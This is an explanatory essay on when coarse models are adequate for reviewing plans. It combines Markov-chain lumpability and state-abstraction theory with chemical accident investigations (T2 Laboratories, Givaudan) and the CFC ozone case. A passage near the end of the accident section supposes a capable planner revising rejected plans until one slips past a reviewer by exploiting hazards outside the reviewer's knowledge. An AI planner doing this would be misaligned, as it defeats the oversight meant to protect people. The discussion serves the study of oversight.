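# Reviewing plans whose consequences depend on science the reviewer does not know

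## When is a coarse model good enough, and what happens when a variable is missing?

A coarse model describes the world using a few summary quantities and ignores the rest. Every reviewer, meaning the person, body or AI system that decides whether a proposed plan may go ahead, works with one. An engineer can soundly approve a boiler by tracking its pressure and temperature, without tracking the path of each water molecule. A coarse model is good enough unless the omitted detail can change the reviewer's conclusion about whether the plan will do harm.

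### A condition for adequacy

A coarse model is good enough for a given plan if two conditions hold. First, the harm must depend only on quantities the model tracks. Second, at each step of the plan, situations that look alike in the model must have the same chances of leading to each coarse state that could come next.

In symbols, let $s$ be the full state of the world and $z = f(s)$ the coarse state, where many different $s$ share one $z$. Let the plan consist of steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The requirement on harm is that $\text{harm}(s) = g(f(s))$ for some function $g$. The requirement on steps is that, for every step $a$ in the plan and all coarse states $z$ and $z'$,

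$$P(f(s_{\text{next}}) = z' \mid s, a) = p(z' \mid z, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } f(s) = z.$$

The right-hand side contains no $s$. Once that holds, the chance of a whole coarse history is a product,

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n \mid s_0) = p(z_1 \mid z_0, a_1)\, p(z_2 \mid z_1, a_2) \cdots p(z_n \mid z_{n-1}, a_n),$$

and a reviewer who has the right values of $p$ gets the exact chance of harm without ever learning $s$.

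The condition covers only the steps in the plan under review. A model can meet it for every plan a factory has run so far and fail it for the next one, because the next one includes a step whose result depends on something that did not affect any earlier step. A reviewer's good record with one kind of plan is therefore rather weak evidence that the reviewer's model is adequate for another kind.

### Lumpability and state abstraction

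The requirement on steps comes from the theory of Markov chains, which are processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell asked when one can merge the states of such a chain into groups and still have a Markov chain. They called this property "lumpability", as *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) recounts. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that a chain is lumpable exactly when, for any groups G and H, every state in G has the same total probability of moving into H.

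Kemeny and Snell illustrate the condition with the weather in the Land of Oz. A sunny day is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. After rain or snow, the next day has the same weather with probability one half and each of the other two kinds with probability one quarter. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" satisfies the condition, because both lead to sun with probability one quarter. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" violates it, because snow follows sun half the time but follows rain only a quarter of the time.

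For a forecaster who records only "snow" or "no snow", the chance of snow tomorrow depends on more than today's record. It is 3/8 if it snowed yesterday but not today, and 3/10 if the last snow fell the day before yesterday. Tomorrow's weather actually depends only on today's, but yesterday's snow is a clue to whether today is sunny or rainy, which the forecaster did not write down. Atay and colleagues describe such memory effects as the usual result of merging states in a way that does not match the symmetries of the underlying process.

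Exact lumpability is rare because merging states typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. Gurvits and Ledoux showed that the lumpable chains are nowhere dense among all chains. Loosely, this means some arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities will always spoil a working lumping.

Plans involve choices as well as chance, and the theory of state abstraction covers both. It applies to Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are Markov chains in which an agent picks an action at each step and collects a reward. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the theory into one framework with five rules for merging states, which are summarised in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman). The strictest rule preserves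 the rewards and transitions of every action. Progressively looser rules preserve the value of each action under every policy, the value of each action under the best policy only, the best action and its value, and finally the best action alone. An optimal plan for the merged problem is also optimal in the original under every rule except the loosest.

Their test world shows that a model detailed enough for finding the best plan may be too coarse for judging someone else's. It is a small grid with a position (X and Y), a Color and a Counter. An agent may raise Color at any time, for a penalty that rises with the current Color, but the best route never does so. A planner looking for that route can therefore ignore Color, but a reviewer has to track it, because the plan under review may well raise Color and the penalty would then depend on its current value. The loosest rule keeps only X, which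 is too little even for the planner. The reviewer needs the strictest rule, applied to harm instead of reward, but only for the steps in the plan.

### Approximate models, and how their errors add up

No real system will meet an exact condition, so the practical issue is how wrong the reviewer goes when merged states behave almost alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relax the strictest rule. They merge two states when, for every action, the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and so do the chances of moving into each merged group. They then prove that the best plan in the merged problem loses at most

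$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma(|S| - 1))}{(1 - \gamma)^3}$$

of value in the real one. Here $|S|$ is the number of full states and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future reward. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the loss is zero, in agreement with the exact theory. Away from zero the guarantee is very loose. With a hundred states and $\gamma = 0.95$, no plan can be worth more than 20, and the bound passes 20 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.000013.

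Up to a point, merging states did less harm in practice than the formula allows. Abel and colleagues ran experiments with a simpler rule, which merged states based on the value of each action under the best policy. In Taxi, a task where an agent must collect and deliver passengers, merging did no damage until the tolerance $\varepsilon$ reached somewhere between 0.02 and 0.025, after which performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the loss of information the agent needed to reach the goal at all. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal plans, performance declined gradually instead. So, at least when success depends on one particular distinction, good performance at one tolerance gives little warning that a slightly larger one will fail.

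Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, work out how errors build up over many steps. Let $p_k$ be the true probability distribution over full states after $k$ steps and $\tilde p_k$ the one that the coarse model predicts. The gap between them is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. Write $P$ for the true transition matrix, $\Pi$ for the coarse one, and $A$ for the matrix that spreads the probability of each coarse state back over the full states inside it. Then

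$$\|\tilde p_k - p_k\|_1 \;\le\; \|\tilde p_0 - p_0\|_1 + k\,\|\Pi A - A P\|_\infty .$$

The gap after any step is the previous gap, carried forward by the true dynamics, plus a new mismatch from using the coarse dynamics for that step. Carrying a gap forward cannot enlarge it, because the probabilities of moving from any state to every state, including itself, sum to one. The total gap is therefore at most the initial gap plus the sum of the new mismatches. If the model starts with the correct distribution and the mismatch is 0.01 per step, the gap after ten steps is at most 0.1, so the probability of any particular event is off by at most 0.05. After 200 steps the bound reaches 2, the largest possible gap between two distributions, and no longer rules anything out. If the plan's steps have different matrices, the same argument gives the sum of their separate mismatches.

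Growth in proportion to the number of steps is fairly good news for anyone reviewing long plans, but the formula requires $P$, the full dynamics. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) also requires the full rates to find the coarse transition rates that come closest to an exact lumping. These methods are useful to a scientist who has the detailed model and wants one that takes less computation. A reviewer who never had the detailed model cannot compute the mismatch, and may assume it is 0.01 when it is actually as large as possible.

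### Wrong values and missing variables

Suppose the reviewer's model puts a storeroom at 15 degrees when it is really at 25. The model includes temperature but has the wrong value, which a thermometer reading can correct. A wrong transition probability can also be corrected, by repeating the step and counting the outcomes. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

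A missing variable is a quantity that affects the outcome but is not in the model. Collecting more of the same data does not add it. The estimates still converge, but to an average over the values the missing variable took while the data were collected. The forecaster in Oz, after a thousand years of recording only "snow" and "no snow", will put the chance of snow after a snowless day at one third. The true chance is never one third, because it is one half after a sunny day and one quarter after a rainy one.

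An analyst can sometimes infer a missing variable from the memory it leaves in the record, as with the 3/8 and the 3/10 above. Atay and colleagues make precise how far this can go. Let $X_t$ be the full state at time $t$, $Y_t$ the coarse state, and $Y_{\text{past}}$ the coarse states before it. The conditional mutual information $I(U; V \mid W)$ measures how much learning $V$ reduces one's uncertainty about $U$ if one already has $W$. Then

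$$I(Y_{t+1}; X_t \mid Y_t) = I(Y_{t+1}; Y_{\text{past}} \mid Y_t) + I(Y_{t+1}; X_t \mid Y_t, Y_{\text{past}}).$$

The left side is everything the full state would add to a forecast of the next coarse state. The term in $Y_{\text{past}}$ alone is the part an analyst could recover from the coarse history. The last term is the part that no coarse record can provide, however long, and it may be the whole amount. Atay and colleagues note that a coarse process can be perfectly Markov while the full state still holds extra information about its future.

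In a simple case, someone flips a coin hidden from the reviewer before each step, and the step works if the coin lands heads. Half the steps in the record succeed, and the record contains no pattern to find. A planner who can see the coin or turn it over can make every step work, or every step fail, while the reviewer still calculates with a success rate of one half.

Statistical methods for choosing between models do not remove the difficulty. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based RL* (2015) begins with the choice between a coarse description and a finer one that uses additional features. To compare the two, the analyst needs data that includes those features.

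### A residue that nobody tracks

A hidden variable can also stay within a harmless range throughout the available records. For example, plans might be sequences of two kinds of step, A and B. Each A leaves one unit of a residue that nothing removes. Step B causes harm if at least three units are present and is harmless otherwise. Every plan starts with no residue. The reviewer's model tracks whether harm has occurred but doesn't track the residue.

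Harm takes three As and then a B, so all 14 sequences of one, two or three steps are safe. Of the 16 four-step sequences, only AAAB is harmful. A reviewer who checks single steps, pairs or even all eight triples will correctly judge each one safe, including AAA and AAB, the two overlapping triples in AAAB.

Longer plans are much worse, as a count of all possible sequences shows.

| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Harmful plans | Share harmful |
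|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| 6 | 64 | 22 | 34% |
| 8 | 256 | 163 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 848 | 83% |

A reviewer who extrapolated from the short plans would expect no harm at ten steps, where five plans in six do harm. Reviewing longer fragments doesn't solve this, because whatever length the reviewer chooses, a high enough threshold would confine the harm to longer plans. If B needed ten units of residue instead of three, for example, every sequence of up to ten steps would be safe and the shortest harmful one would have eleven.

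Step B breaks the requirement on steps. From the one coarse state "no harm so far", B leads to harm with probability 0 if two units are present and with probability 1 if three are. Those two situations could share a group only if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of Abel and colleagues were 1. The coarse model can still give the right answer for BAAA and fourteen other four-step plans because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Michel and Siegle similarly find that the usual lumpability conditions are stricter than zero error requires. But only someone who knew about the residue could tell which of the sixteen answers to distrust.

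Experience would not help either. A plant that had run a million three-step plans, each from a clean start, would have a million harmless results. That record would correct a wrong estimate of B's danger in those conditions, but it would not reveal the effect of the residue, because no run used B after the residue had reached three units. The search for memory effects would also find nothing, because every result in the record is the same.

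Adding a counter with the values 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more" is enough to make the condition hold exactly for plans of any length. Adding measurements of other things instead, however many, would still leave AAAB approved.

### Why omitted detail usually does not matter

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has an argument for why coarse review should work. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he hypothesizes that for most systems, the information relevant "far away", meaning distant in space or late in time, has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also hypothesizes that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth presents the summaries' small size as an empirical finding, and no theorem guarantees it.

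Billiards on a frictionless table show how detail about the starting state can lose its value for prediction. When a shot is slightly off, the error in angle grows at each collision by a factor of about $L/2R$, where $L$ is the distance between balls and $R$ their radius. With balls ten radii apart the factor is five, so ten collisions multiply the error almost ten million times, and even a tiny uncertainty about the start makes the later positions unpredictable. (This is consistent with the bound of Michel and Siegle, which limits errors in probabilities rather than positions.) Collisions conserve the total energy, however, so an energy estimate that is one per cent off at the start is still one per cent off an hour later. A forecast for the distant future can use the energy, the number of balls and the size of the table, but further detail about the start adds almost nothing.

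If most systems are like this, a reviewer who tracks the few lasting quantities loses little. But the hypothesis combines several claims. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the programme, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that functions of redundant or conserved information describe those abstractions well. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) discusses with Wentworth whether such abstractions depend on one's goals, using pressure as the example. For review, it matters more that a natural variable can still be missing from a particular reviewer's model. Wentworth grants, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that people on an island near the equator may never form the concept of snow.

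The argument also has a physical limit, because small details stop mattering only if nothing responds to them. A difference of a fraction of a millimetre in the cut of a key affects nothing in a house except the lock, where it determines whether the key works. Wentworth uses the example of a tree in the same discussion. If a single tree were all that remained of the earth, most of its genetic sequence would predict nothing far away, but with many genetically similar trees around, the sequence becomes relevant across a continent. A device that amplifies a small difference makes that difference matter again, and step B does this by turning the gap between two units and three into the difference between safety and harm.

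Amplification alone is less of a threat than this may suggest. In a chaotic system the smallest change can produce very large differences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains with the butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a tornado three weeks later. But AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence. A planner cannot direct a tornado by releasing a butterfly, because every other small disturbance matters just as much. A lock responds to one small difference and is unaffected by nearly all the others, so a planner who knows that difference can rely on it. Locks, triggers, catalysts and living cells therefore deserve more suspicion from a reviewer than the weather does, especially if the plan comes from an automated search, which can find such a mechanism without anyone understanding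 it.

### How coarse an adequate model can be

A very coarse model can be adequate if it keeps the right variable. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar with hardly any model, by tracking whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Chemists also rely on a coarse model when they sort many substances into a modest number of reactivity groups.

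Atay and colleagues describe a model that shows the effect of omitting a single variable. A hundred agents each hold opinion 0 or opinion 1. At each step, one agent looks at another and either copies its opinion or takes the opposite one. The full description has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, the number of agents with opinion 1 is an adequate summary, and it has only 101 possible values. (*Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) gives the general condition under which a sum over components remains a Markov chain.) Now suppose the agents form two communities of fifty and meet members of the other community less often than members of their own. The current total is no longer enough, and forecasts also depend on past totals. Keeping a separate count for each community makes the description exact again, with 2,601 states. If a reviewer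 has only the total, adding other measurements won't correct the forecasts unless one of them shows how the opinions divide between the communities.

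## How does review fail when the science is known, but not to the reviewer?

A reviewer may not know about a variable that is common knowledge among chemists. Industrial accidents show what happens then, and *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) collects many of them. It is a study by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot make or enforce rules. The study covers reactive incidents, which are sudden, uncontrolled chemical reactions that produce enough heat, pressure or gas to do serious harm.

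### What the 2002 study found

The investigators searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news accounts, for incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. They counted an incident only if it had serious consequences, such as injuries, major property damage or an evacuation. They left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacture, military uses and ordinary burning in air. That left 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

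More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals not covered by the two federal process safety rules. These rules, one from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and one from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), require certain plants to review their hazards formally. About 60 per cent of the incidents involved chemicals that had no published instability rating or had the lowest one, which means "no special hazard". Yet over 90 per cent involved hazards already documented in literature available to the chemical industry.

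The Board treats the 167 as a sample and draws no conclusions from it about accident rates or trends. No agency was counting reactive incidents. OSHA's database contained 70 per cent of them, but OSHA had labelled none as reactive. The coverage figures include incidents from before the rules existed, and for about a fifth of the incidents the investigators could not tell whether the rules covered the chemicals. The figures therefore measure how well the lists of chemicals match the accidents, not whether plants under the rules have fewer accidents.

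Information about causes was even scarcer, available for only 37 incidents. More than 60 per cent of those involved a failure to identify or evaluate the hazard. The hazard was previously unknown in only one of the 37.

### Why lists of dangerous substances miss so much

Both federal rules use lists of chemicals to decide which plants must carry out a review, though OSHA's rule also covers large stocks of flammable liquids and gases. OSHA chose the reactive chemicals for its list from a National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standard that rated 325 substances from 0 to 4. It took the 38 rated 3 or 4. EPA chose none of the substances on its list for their reactivity, because it could find no inherent property that would identify the dangerous ones.

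EPA faced a real difficulty, because whether a substance reacts dangerously depends on the temperature, the pressure, the quantity, any impurities and whatever else is present. The NFPA rating measures only how unstable a pure substance is by itself in storage, with some allowance for contact with water. NFPA designed it for firefighters arriving at an emergency, and told the Board that it was not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list. A reviewer who has only the ratings cannot distinguish two substances rated 0, even though one may react violently with a third chemical that leaves the other unchanged. Once a plan includes mixing, the ratings no longer meet the requirement on steps for an adequate coarse model.

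A longer list does not solve this, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of substances.

| What the reviewer lists | Single entries | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 groups of chemicals | 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 325 rated substances | 325 | 52,650 | about 5.7 million |
| 200,000 regulated chemicals | 200,000 | about 20 billion | about 1,300 trillion |

The last row uses a round figure for the number of chemicals in national and international regulations, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board puts at over 200,000. Most combinations are presumably harmless, but a list of single substances doesn't show which combinations are dangerous. As with the residue that built up unnoticed in the earlier example, the danger doesn't come from any single item the reviewer checks.

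An explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995 killed five employees who were blending two powders. NFPA rated the powders 1 and 2, too low for OSHA's list, and had no rating for the mixture. The company that ordered the mixture had rated it 3 on its own data sheet. It had therefore already judged the mixture dangerous, but OSHA's list did not cover mixtures.

At Whitehall Leather in Michigan in 1999, the reviewer was a shift supervisor deciding where a tanker should unload. He had only ever received one chemical on that shift, so he assumed this was another load of it and sent the driver to the usual tank. The tanker held a different chemical, which reacted with the one in the tank to produce a toxic gas that killed the driver. Neither chemical had a rating or was on OSHA's list, and each could have been stored safely on its own.

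After the Napp explosion, six labour unions petitioned OSHA to widen its rule and consider adding the substances rated 1 and 2. The Board calculated that this would still have covered fewer than half of the chemicals in its 167 incidents. Two industry associations opposed any expansion, arguing that it would be expensive, especially for small businesses, and bring little benefit. Their objection is somewhat persuasive against a longer list, which would cover many harmless uses of mildly reactive substances and still miss most of the accidents, but less so against the Board's proposal to cover combinations of chemicals and process conditions.

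A high rating is still a good reason to look closely. Only about 10 per cent of the incidents involved substances rated 3 or 4, but these are a tiny fraction of the chemicals in use, so each may well be far more dangerous than average. The mistake is to treat a substance as safe because it has a low rating or none.

A company can still misjudge a chemical that is on OSHA's list. In 1999 an explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania killed five people while the company was making its first full-scale batch of a listed chemical with a rating of 3. The company knew about the hazard but evaluated it badly.

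### Sorting chemicals into groups

A reviewer can assess combinations of chemicals without learning the chemistry of each one. The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a program from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), sorts chemicals into reactive groups and predicts what may happen when members of two groups meet. If 40 groups were enough, a complete chart would need 780 entries for pairs of different groups and 40 for pairs within a group. Adding a new chemical would require no new entries once someone had assigned it to a group.

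Unlike the list of ratings, the groups keep the information that matters for mixing. Acids differ from one another, but for many purposes a reviewer only needs to know that a chemical is an acid. The method works to the extent that the members of a group behave alike.

Charts of this kind leave out variables too. Most of the companies the U.S. Chemical Safety Board surveyed considered only two chemicals at a time, so they could miss an impurity that sets off a reaction between two others. A plain chart of pairs also doesn't show the mixture's temperature or quantity, or whether gas can escape. Of the 167 incidents, 36 per cent came from incompatible chemicals, where a chart is most useful. Another 35 per cent were runaway reactions, in which a mixture produces heat faster than it can lose it, and a reviewer usually needs test data to foresee those.

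Few of the surveyed companies used the available programs. Seven of the nine had a chart of incompatible chemicals, generally based on literature or expert opinion, but only two used NOAA's worksheet. Five called computer tools "not valuable". The survey did not establish whether they had tried the tools or didn't know what the tools could do.

Some knowledge was never published. One company had compiled over 60,000 results from its own tests of reactive chemicals. The surveyed companies typically did not share such data, citing reasons such as legal liability, trade secrets and the need for an expert to interpret the results.

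### T2 Laboratories: a solvent that also reacted

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. An explosion there on 19 December 2007 killed four people and injured 32. The owners had designed the process and decided it was safe to run, so they were both planner and reviewer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs what they knew.

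The two owners were a chemical engineer and a chemist. Both had bachelor's degrees and had worked in the chemical industry, but neither had experience with reactive processes. Their business had been blending solvents. When a fuel distributor asked them in 1998 to make the additive, they waited two years before agreeing. The distributor's president, who had a doctorate in chemistry and more than 20 years' experience, then supplied patents and research help. Like most patents, these described how to make the product but not what could go wrong. The chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel and never saw an extreme release of heat.

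The first step of the process was supposed to give off heat. But if the mixture got hot enough, one of the ingredients also reacted with the solvent, which released heat far more violently than the first reaction. The owners probably did not know about this second reaction. The laboratory tests had stopped just below the temperature at which it begins.

Full-scale production started in January 2004. The first batch produced unexpected heat, so the owners added cooling to that step. The fifth batch ran out of control. The tenth also got hotter than expected, but the problem was less severe. The owners changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to find the cause. After the eleventh, the engineer wrote to the investors to announce a successful start. In 2005, beginning with the 42nd batch, the company made its batches a third larger, and the Board found no record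 of any further analysis. By December 2007, the company was producing three batches a week.

The owners had responded to the excess heat as if their model only had a wrong value in it. The model already included heat and cooling, so they adjusted the cooling. But it left out the fact that the solvent could react, and adjusting the cooling could not correct that. The omission had no consequences as long as the cooling worked, so the 164 batches after the tenth were poor evidence that the process was safe without cooling.

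During the 175th batch the cooling failed, most likely because of a single fault in a system that had no backup. An operator reported the problem to the owners at 1:23 pm, and they returned to the site. The reaction was already out of control, but the engineer, who knew the process best, did not expect an explosion. He told one employee that he thought there would be a fire, motioned people away, and went back into the control room. The reactor exploded at 1:33, killing him and three employees and injuring 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

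Preventing the explosion would have required very little equipment. The reactor had a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure, which the owners had sized for normal operation. Once the second reaction had started, a disk set to burst at the pressure the owners had chosen probably could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. But if the same disk had burst at a much lower pressure, it would probably have vented the first reaction in time to prevent the second.

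Several outsiders had a chance to notice the problem. A design consultant told T2 that it needed a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process asking what would happen if each part deviated from the plan. The Board found no evidence that T2 did one. Neither federal rule applied, because the process used no listed chemicals and OSHA found that the mixture in the first step did not count as a flammable liquid. Another consultant prepared the company's report for emergency services from a list of raw materials. He did not know that T2 was turning them into a toxic product, so the report omitted that product.

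The owners' ignorance was not unusual for people with their training. A 2006 survey of 180 university chemical engineering departments in the United States found that only 11 per cent required students to learn process safety, and another 13 per cent offered it as an option. Checking that a plan comes from a qualified engineer may therefore tell a reviewer little about whether the engineer knows this kind of hazard.

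### Givaudan: an explosion from sugar

T2 at least knew it was handling dangerous chemicals. D.D. Williamson, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, made caramel colouring for food at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. On 12 November 2024, an explosion there killed two employees and seriously injured three others. The reactor had contained sugar syrup, water, an acid, an alkali and an additive to reduce foam.

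The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Batch Reactor Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour Facility* (2025) describes tests in which a laboratory heated these ingredients in closed vessels. The mixture began to heat itself within the reactor's normal operating range and reached temperatures and pressures far beyond what the reactor could withstand. The sugar syrup did the same on its own. The board's final report, *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), confirmed that the sugar had decomposed, giving off heat and carbon dioxide.

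Normally, steam and gas escaped through a valve at the top of the reactor, carrying heat away. That day the valve stuck shut, and the investigators could not establish why. The emergency relief system opened as designed, but it needed to be about four times larger to prevent the explosion. The operators had followed the usual procedure, and the plant had been making this product since at least 2012. A chart of incompatible pairs might not have helped, because the explosion did not require a second chemical. The reviewer needed to know how the sugar behaves when it is hot and gas cannot escape.

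People at the plant had come very close to knowing this. In 2008 outside consultants led a hazard and operability study of the four reactors then in use. They considered a blocked vent valve as a cause of high pressure and counted the cooling and the relief system among the safeguards, but they did not list decomposing sugar as a possible cause. They had anticipated the kind of fault that set off the explosion 16 years later. Because they had not considered the sugar decomposing, nobody could see that the safeguards might be too weak for that fault.

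The study also recommended measuring the heat from a reaction between two other ingredients, which went into a different product. When the company tested that product's full recipe in 2012, the mixture heated itself rapidly and produced a large amount of gas. The test revealed the real danger, even though the review that led to it had focused on the wrong ingredients. But the company did not find out which ingredient was responsible. It assumed the problem was confined to this product and installed larger relief valves only on the two reactors that made it.

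The company had in effect linked the hazard to one product code instead of to sugar. If it had grouped its products by ingredient, the 2012 result would have made most of them suspect. When the company added two reactors in 2021, the design team did not know about the tests or the larger valves. The team copied the relief system of an older reactor, although the plant had no record of how that system had been sized. It also decided that the new reactors needed no hazard analysis of their own because the design was a copy.

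The supplier's data sheet for the syrup did not mention the danger of decomposition, although another manufacturer's sheet for a similar syrup did. A reviewer who relied on the sheet that came with the syrup would have been warned only if it had been bought from the other manufacturer.

Sugar did not affect whether federal rules required the plant to review its hazards. EPA's rule had applied because the plant stored a large amount of ammonia solution, but it stopped applying in 2007, when the plant reduced its stock below the threshold. The product in the reactor in 2024 contained no ammonia.

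The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that the designers would have had much better opportunities to discover the hazard if both rules had covered the plant. That seems right, but coverage does not guarantee that a company will do the required reviews. EPA's rule applied to the plant in 2003, when a vessel of caramel colouring exploded and killed a worker, and the company had not carried out the hazard reviews that the rule required.

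### Since 2002

Neither OSHA nor EPA has widened its rule as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended in 2002. Since then the Board has investigated 15 more incidents involving reactive chemicals that the rules do not cover, including those at T2 and in Louisville. These incidents killed 31 people, 15 of them at the West Fertilizer Company in 2013. They show that the gap the Board described in 2002 remained in 2026, but not whether such accidents are becoming more or less common, because the Board chooses which accidents to investigate.

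The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has also been updating the study itself. Its *CSB Reactive Hazards Study Survey of Industry Practices* is a draft questionnaire for 24 randomly selected companies and contains no results. Its questions include how far regulation determines what each company does about reactive chemicals, and how often safety specialists help assess a process. A survey of this size can reveal common habits but may easily miss rare ones. If 5 per cent of companies followed some practice, a random sample of 24 would include none of them about 29 per cent of the time.

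### What the 90 per cent figure implies

If over 90 per cent of the incidents involved documented hazards, preventing most of them required no new science. Only one of the 37 incidents with known causes involved a previously unknown hazard, which supports the same conclusion. For ordinary industrial plans, this is a strong argument for making reviewers search the literature and consult people who know it.

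The figure is less exact than it looks, however, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also reports that it could not determine the type of reaction in 23 per cent of the incidents. Both numbers can be right, since one can know that a chemical has documented hazards without knowing exactly how it reacted in the accident. But in that case some of the accidents must have been matched rather loosely to the literature.

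"Documented" hazards also vary in how specifically and how widely they have been described. The causes of runaway reactions are in standard reference books, and in that sense the danger at T2 was well known. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board searched for published information on the reactivity hazards of making T2's product and found none. The decomposition of sugar was described on one manufacturer's data sheet and in a few technical references. After an accident, investigators also know which reaction to look up, whereas a reviewer beforehand has to consider every reaction the plan might cause.

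The figure also doesn't measure how well reviewers catch documented hazards. Reviewers might see 10,000 dangerous plans with documented hazards and ten with undocumented ones. If they stopped 99 per cent of the first group and none of the second, 100 plans with documented hazards and ten with undocumented ones would get through, and 91 per cent of the resulting accidents would involve documented hazards. If they instead saw only 100 plans with documented hazards and ten with undocumented ones, and stopped none of them, the share would still be 91 per cent. The 2002 study can't be used to distinguish these cases because it counted accidents but not the plans that reviewers had stopped.

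The figure also describes accidents. The people at T2 and in Louisville did not want an explosion, and they did not choose hazards based on whether a reviewer would recognise them. If companies kept proposing the same kinds of plan, a reviewer who knew the entire literature and rejected every plan with a documented hazard would prevent about nine tenths of the accidents. But a capable planner might revise each rejected plan until one passes. Any harmful plan that then got through would depend on something outside the literature, and there could be many more such plans than the accident record suggests.

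## What happens when nobody knew the variable existed?

A literature search can protect a reviewer against documented hazards, but not against a variable nobody has discovered. Two well-studied examples are a refrigerant adopted around 1930 and a drug first given to people in 2006, both of which passed the tests of their day. The science behind the refrigerant's missing variable took decades to develop, but existing laboratory methods could have revealed the drug's missing variable.

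### Chlorofluorocarbons

Early refrigerators used gases that could injure people if they leaked. Ethylene burns, while ammonia and sulphur dioxide are corrosive and toxic. The Frigidaire Corporation wanted a safer gas and chose dichlorodifluoromethane, now better known as CFC-12. It is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine.

At the company's suggestion, the U.S. Bureau of Mines tested how poisonous the gas was. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) explain in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* that the new refrigerant was meant to reduce health and explosion hazards, so these hazards had "primary attention". They also noted that the public had never before been widely exposed to the vapour of an organic fluorine compound. Frigidaire chose the gas based on their results and a preliminary study at another laboratory, while the Bureau was still working out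 which concentrations would kill an animal.

Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests products for safety, designed its experiments around the brief, high exposure that a householder, repairman or firefighter might meet. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* describes how the testers exposed groups of 12 guinea pigs to a range of concentrations. They removed three animals from each group after five minutes, three after 30 minutes, three after one hour and three after two hours, then observed them or examined their organs within ten days. According to *Fluorocarbon 12*, guinea pigs in a 1933 study showed effects such as tremors when CFC-12 made up 20 to 30 per cent of the air. Yant (1932), in *Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane*, described the gas's toxicity as "remarkably low". Thomas Midgley of Frigidaire had already made the same case at a chemists' meeting in 1930 by inhaling the gas and putting out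 a candle with his breath.

These findings still stand. CFC-12 does not burn, and it is poisonous only in large amounts. But the reviewers had no variable for what happens to the gas after it leaves the room.

The harm happens in the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them down, so they eventually drift upwards. At heights of about 20 to 40 kilometres, stronger ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

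$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. The chemical stability that made CFC-12 safe in a kitchen also let it reach the stratosphere intact.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this mechanism in 1974. They estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which then held only about five years' worth of production. If emissions stayed constant, concentrations would therefore rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Longer toxicity tests would not have revealed any of this. In 1967 researchers kept five animal species in air containing CFC-12 for 90 days. Three of the animals died, but the researchers saw no signs of toxicity.

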